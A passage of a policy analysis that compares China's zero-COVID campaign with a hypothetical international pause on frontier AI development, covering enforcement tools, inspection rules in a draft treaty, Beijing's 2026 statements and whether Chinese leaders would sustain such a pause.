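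According to the post, enforcement would probably also be inconsistent. It cites the 2025 edition of Concordia AI's report *State of AI Safety in China*, which describes the AI enforcement of the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a newer edition in July 2026, so this description may be out of date. Companies still seem to have influence. When the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies regulated AI companions in April 2026, they dropped requirements from the final version that industry would have found hard to meet, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

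Zero-COVID was a campaign too, and it lasted almost three years, but new outbreaks kept its purpose visible to officials. In a successful pause, months could pass without any visible violation, and officials would turn to problems their superiors could see. According to the post, some laboratories would also look for ways around the rules, which would be easier once inspectors were focused elsewhere.

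### Which zero-COVID tools would still work

Central inspection teams would be the most useful tool. Beijing sent teams to every province during zero-COVID, and its inspectors had earlier exposed the false pollution figures. Under a pause, they would have a short list of large sites to visit. If a city still protected its companies, Beijing could take over enforcement, as it did in Shanghai in 2022. But the teams would need engineers, because ordinary officials could not tell forbidden training from permitted work.

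Dismissing local officials for violations of a pause could lead them to hide those violations. The threat of dismissal made officials tighten COVID controls, but it worked because outbreaks were hard to conceal. A district head who learned that a local company had hidden 500 chips would have good reason to keep quiet if the penalty was dismissal, and neighbouring districts would not discover the chips as they would have discovered an outbreak. Beijing could reduce this risk by punishing officials for concealment and sparing those who reported violations themselves.

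Fear of dismissal could also make officials too strict, as it did under zero-COVID. The line between forbidden AI research and permitted applications would often be unclear, so a nervous university might stop all work near it. This would not weaken the pause, but it would block permitted work and give more researchers a reason to want the pause to end.

Party committees inside companies are another possible enforcement tool. Party officials already work in technology firms and research institutions, and *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* suggests that they could improve compliance if they cared about AI safety. These officials could notice a secret project long before a visiting inspector would. The post cites research that links greater involvement by Party members to more transparent food safety regulation in China. But a company's Party secretary may be as proud of its next model as its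 engineers are, and would report a violation only if Beijing made staying silent riskier than reporting colleagues.

Most of the zero-COVID measures that people in China remember would not help enforce an AI development pause. Closing off residential compounds and having volunteers deliver groceries would not show what a data centre is doing. The chip register is a partial equivalent of the health code, but it only records where owners say their chips are.

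The closest equivalent to a daily COVID test would be a chip that securely reported how its owner was using it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing such a mechanism would take two to five years if it had to withstand covert tampering by a state. Manufacturers would then have to build it into new chips, or engineers would have to add it to old ones.

### What other countries could verify

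During zero-COVID, China's leaders only had to satisfy themselves that the controls were working. Foreign governments could doubt the official death toll, but they had no right to inspect a Chinese hospital. Under a treaty to pause AI development, China would have to convince the United States that Chinese companies were complying and that the government had no secret project of its own.

China's record with COVID is discouraging here. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a Trivium China podcast episode with the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer, suggests that after a major AI security incident Beijing would shut outsiders out instead of sharing what had happened. It bases this on China's handling of COVID-19.

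As a safeguard against this, the draft lets countries request inspections of suspicious sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which are least likely to find small sites.

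Scher said he hoped foreign inspectors could observe each country's search for its own smaller clusters, but thought this would be hard to arrange. If China's leaders ordered it to, the country could probably find its largest data centres and stop their training runs within weeks. Proving to the United States that no hidden clusters were left would take much longer, and it might never be possible to prove that nobody was doing forbidden research.

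## 2026: whether China would keep such a pause for years

Stopping China's largest training runs might take only weeks, but whether the country's leaders would keep them stopped for years depends on what they want from AI. By early December 2026 they had warned several times about AI's dangers but had not publicly committed to slowing its development.

### What Beijing has said

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments had to "forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft agreement. The memo also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in 2023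 wanted mankind to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

The institute compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it would surely have included a Chinese offer to slow down if it had found one. The official statements quoted in the memo are about rules, monitoring and human control.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown. He wrote that this would require China's cooperation. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

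Two days later, a Reuters reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay. According to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a Korean analysis, the question covered both the slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He also called for "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

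Reports differ on what he was rejecting. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) treats his answer as proof that Xi had turned down a slowdown, while the Los Angeles Times presents it as a reply to the demand to hold China back. His answer doesn't mention the pace of AI development. The Chinese version, in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), condemns spreading "threat narratives", which could mean warnings about AI or about China.

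OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects less to a limit on the pace of AI development than to an American company setting it. This fits the ministry's statement on 15 September that no single country or company could find an effective solution. The spokesman probably avoided the question of pace, which left the leaders free to decide later. The state-run Global Times was blunter and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

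Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. It was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

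The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so the public evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account.

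Chinese experts discussed a slowdown more directly at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new essays. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. Both are advisers and can't commit the government. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* adds that the status of the dialogue and incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

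Gao's exception could matter more than his slogan because it might well cover AI systems that design their own successors, which many supporters of a pause fear most. The third edition of China's AI safety framework, published in September, also lists the possibility that a system could learn to improve itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek report on a Guardian article.

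### What China would give up

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that Chinese AI policy alternates between control and growth. The country's leaders let companies grow when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. A good economy also makes it easier to tighten control. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

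| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growing about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Weak | Looser rules |
| Since early 2025 | Strong, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled |

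The crackdown covered almost the same years as zero-COVID and ended at about the same time. In November 2022, the month of the blank-paper protests, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese leaders discovered that their companies had fallen behind. In April 2023, regulators proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules that July were much softer.

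If the pattern holds, China's leaders would be most willing to restrain AI when they feel secure about both technology and growth. Since 2025, they have been confident about the technology but not the economy. However, Singer and Sheehan drew up their theory after the fact from four periods in eight years, so it is a weak basis for predicting the fifth.

China's main economic plan for AI, "AI+", is more about using AI than building frontier models. The State Council's August 2025 version covers six areas, including industry, consumption and government. It aims for more than 70 percent of these areas to be using AI devices, agents and apps within two years, according to Colville's *Is Chinese AI Now Safer Than US AI?*. Under the draft agreement, companies could keep running the models they already have, so most of this plan could go ahead.

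China would lose the better models it might have built, and with them the chance to overtake the United States. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a core part of national sovereignty and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in America's advantage. The loss would matter more to China's leaders than to a factory that can already use existing models.

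Worries about jobs might give a pause some appeal within China. In early 2024, Sheehan asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks, and they put employment sixth. In early 2026, a similar group put it second, almost level with misinformation (*China is getting worried about AI & jobs*). Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction. The AI+ plan told officials to assess the risk to jobs, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promised to address AI's effect on employment.

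In one opinion survey, by contrast, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, thinks some of this enthusiasm is fear. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and Qian argues that people learned then that all they could do was adapt.

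Halting frontier development would do little for workers in the short run, however. Companies can already use existing models to replace some of them, and AI+ encourages companies to use those models more. If the leaders wanted to protect jobs, restricting layoffs would make more sense, as a Beijing arbitrator did by ruling that a company could not dismiss someone just because AI could do the work.

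### A benefit people can see

The COVID record suggests four conditions that would help leaders keep up a pause: a visible benefit, a burden that does not grow, rivals who also hold back, and a good use for the time. Zero-COVID met the first in 2020 and 2021, when people in China could compare low case numbers at home with the deaths abroad. An AI pause would offer no such comparison, because if every major developer held back, no country would suffer the disaster the pause was meant to prevent.

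Many officials may doubt that the disaster was ever likely. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a summary of a New York Times article, quotes someone who asks how the Party could be convinced that an AI inside a computer is a threat when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity. Officials who locked down Shanghai may well believe they could switch off a data centre. They could, but this would help only if they noticed the problem in time and no copies were running elsewhere.

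A serious accident with a frontier model could probably convince Chinese officials quickly that a pause was necessary, since a small episode in Wuhan helped make them worry about jobs. In 2024, a taxi company there complained in a public letter that driverless taxis were taking its drivers' livelihoods, and one of the cars then hit a pedestrian without seriously injuring him. Several influential policy people independently told Sheehan that the outcry had made officials take job losses seriously.

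Keeping the accident in people's minds for ten years would be harder. Fear of COVID faded even though new outbreaks kept reminding people of the virus. A pause would need less public support, but the leaders would still have to believe in a danger they could no longer see.

### A burden that does not grow

Zero-COVID became harder to sustain as the virus grew more infectious. An AI pause could too, as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute.

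Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations when the pause begins, 100 times the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴. After five years, the compute needed will have fallen by a factor of 243 if it falls threefold each year, or 7,776 if it falls sixfold. The table compares the compute the capability would then take with the limit.

| Years after the pause begins | Falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
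|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
| 1 | 33 times | 17 times |
| 2 | 11 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 3.7 times | 0.46 times |
| 4 | 1.2 times | 0.08 times |
| 5 | 0.41 times | 0.013 times |

A permitted amount of compute would become enough for anyone to reach the capability during the third year at the faster rate, or early in the fifth at the slower rate. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest an owner could keep undeclared, would have needed about 200 years to reach it at the start. Five years later, it would need about nine days at the faster rate, or ten months at the slower rate.

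Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but to keep the original margin they would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to less than one within three years at the slower rate, or two at the faster. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual machines in universities and small companies. Enforcement would become more like zero-COVID, because it would affect far more people and annoy more of them.

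The compute needed would probably fall more slowly during a pause. Training methods improve because people work on them, whereas a virus mutates whatever a government orders. Many new methods can also be shown to work only in large experiments, which a compute cap would rule out, and the draft agreement restricts research on such methods as well. If the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the capability would still take 13 times the limit after five years.

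Whether the burden grows therefore depends largely on the research ban, the part inspectors would find hardest to check. Chinese companies also have a special reason to keep looking for efficient methods as long as American export controls limit their supply of chips. Even a perfect ban would leave researchers with ideas that had already been published but not yet tried at scale.

The leaders would also be giving up the gains from new models, and this loss would grow as the pause went on. It would be small at first, because companies and officials need years to make full use of the models they already have. By the fifth year, they might have little left to gain from the old models and a much clearer idea of what new ones could do. Even if the pause seemed easy to keep in its first two years, as zero-COVID did in 2021, that would be weak evidence that the leaders would keep it in the sixth.

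### What rivals do

Other countries' decisions to live with COVID made China's policy look strange by late 2022, but border quarantine could catch most infected travellers, so the policy could still work. An AI pause would depend much more on what rivals do. If American companies kept training larger models, China would give up its chance to catch up and still face whatever danger those models posed.

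The events of late 2022 are the nearest thing to a test of how Chinese leaders react when restraint seems to be losing them their position in AI. In less than a year, regulators went from disciplining technology companies to softening rules at the companies' request, largely because OpenAI had pulled ahead with ChatGPT. The weak economy also pushed them to loosen the rules, so ChatGPT alone may not have been enough.

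One difficulty is that China would be joining a slowdown whose main advocate, Amodei, wants it to stay behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and should therefore keep that lead "as large as possible". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

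Americans have a similar reason for doubt. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that the fear of losing to China does not depend much on the measured gap, because Chinese models have consistently tested months behind. In September, the House Speaker said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). At the November summit, Trump rejected "anything to control or stifle" AI.

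In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, but that some restraints are worth keeping whatever the other side does. For example, an army endangers itself if it lets its weapons start a war without permission, and both sides gain from a hotline. Xi and Trump reportedly agreed on these two kinds of restraint in 2026, so their agreements are poor evidence that they would agree to a pause, which would require far more trust between them.

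There is a good argument that China should want a pause more than the United States does, because a verified pause would also bind the United States, which is ahead. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months could grow until China could never catch up, and Beijing would be better off if both sides stopped than if it lost. But if Chinese leaders expect to catch up, a pause would keep China in second place. DeepSeek's success in 2025 gave them some reason to think they could close the gap.

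Beijing might accept second place for a while if inspections were good. Without such inspections, an intelligence report of a secret American project, even a false one, could end China's pause.

### A use for the time

Vaccination could have made it much safer to end zero-COVID, but China left much of the vaccination undone. A pause would likewise need something that made it safer to resume AI development, most obviously methods for keeping very capable AI under human control and reliable tests of whether those methods work.

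Vaccination was a much easier job than controlling AI far more capable than people. By 2021 the vaccines existed, trials had measured how well they worked, and officials could count how many people over 80 still needed a dose. Nobody has a comparable method for controlling such AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted in MIRI's memo, told an American panel in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep such a system safe enough. He has also said that giving it reasons to protect humankind "may take decades".

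Testing is difficult too. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. A government that can't tell whether the work is finished will struggle to say when the pause should end, and leaders may lose patience with a pause that has no clear end.

A pause has one advantage over zero-COVID here. Mayors gained almost nothing by vaccinating the elderly, but if a treaty let companies resume training after passing agreed safety tests, those with the most to lose from the pause would have a strong reason to pay for the research needed to pass. They would also lobby for easy tests, as they did over the 2023 rules, so someone else would have to set the standard.

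Companies could do much of this research on existing models, including ones trained above the limit. Some of it would be harder, because a method that controls today's models may fail on stronger ones, and nobody would be allowed to build those to test it. The ban on better training methods could also apply to safety research that happens to make models more capable.

Some preparations are more like vaccination because governments already know how to carry them out. During the pause, they could agree on which accidents to report, rehearse their response and retrain workers. These steps would reduce the harm if development resumed, but they would not solve the problem of control.

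The greater risk in China may be that a successful pause makes preparation seem less urgent. Success against the virus had this effect, and a few years without an AI accident could too. China's leaders would then have to choose between extending the pause and resuming development unprepared.

### A burden on only a few companies

Zero-COVID may be weaker evidence against a lasting pause than it appears. A pause would directly restrict very few people, and most of the country would keep their existing AI tools and might hardly notice. On this view, a pause would avoid the pressures that broke zero-COVID and could last much longer.

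The crackdown on technology companies supports this view. In those years, the government all but destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Singer and Sheehan write that the government showed little hesitation. Owners and investors lost fortunes but could not force the Party to stop.

The argument is right that a pause would be very unlikely to set off protests like those in 39 cities against zero-COVID. But protests were only part of why zero-COVID ended, and a pause would add the fear of falling behind a rival, which zero-COVID did not. China's leaders would feel that fear even if nobody protested. They eased the crackdown after less than three years, partly because they feared they were losing ground.

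The small number of people affected would also make the pause easier to end. Local officials across the country spent three years enforcing zero-COVID, and for most of that time dropping it would have been embarrassing. A pause would have no such workforce, and the leaders could lift it by telling a few company heads they could resume training.

### One leader's change of mind

One argument that a pause would fail is that Xi can end almost any policy in China. His government dropped zero-COVID ten days after the *People's Daily* published a promise to keep it. An AI pause would also depend on him, so China's foreign partners might learn that it had ended only after Chinese companies had started training again. They might never find out, since Beijing could keep announcing that the pause was in force.

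Foreign inspectors would make a secret reversal harder. Under the draft agreement they would already be at the declared data centres, so Beijing would have to expel or deceive them before using those chips for a large training run. Such a run can also take weeks or months, giving other governments some time to respond. No comparable outsiders could have warned that zero-COVID was about to end. But other governments would get less warning of an end to the pause, or none, if China had hidden chips or had found a way to train with far less compute.

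Xi's power can also keep a restriction in place for longer. His commitment to zero-COVID helped it last through most of 2022. If he became convinced that advanced AI threatened the Party's control, he could hold Chinese companies back for years against their wishes. A US president might find that harder because the policy may not survive the next election.

A pause that depends on one person's conviction could therefore last a long time or end in a week, and outsiders would have little way to predict which. Xi turned 73 in 2026. A pause meant to last for decades would also need the support of his successors, and nobody knows who they will be.
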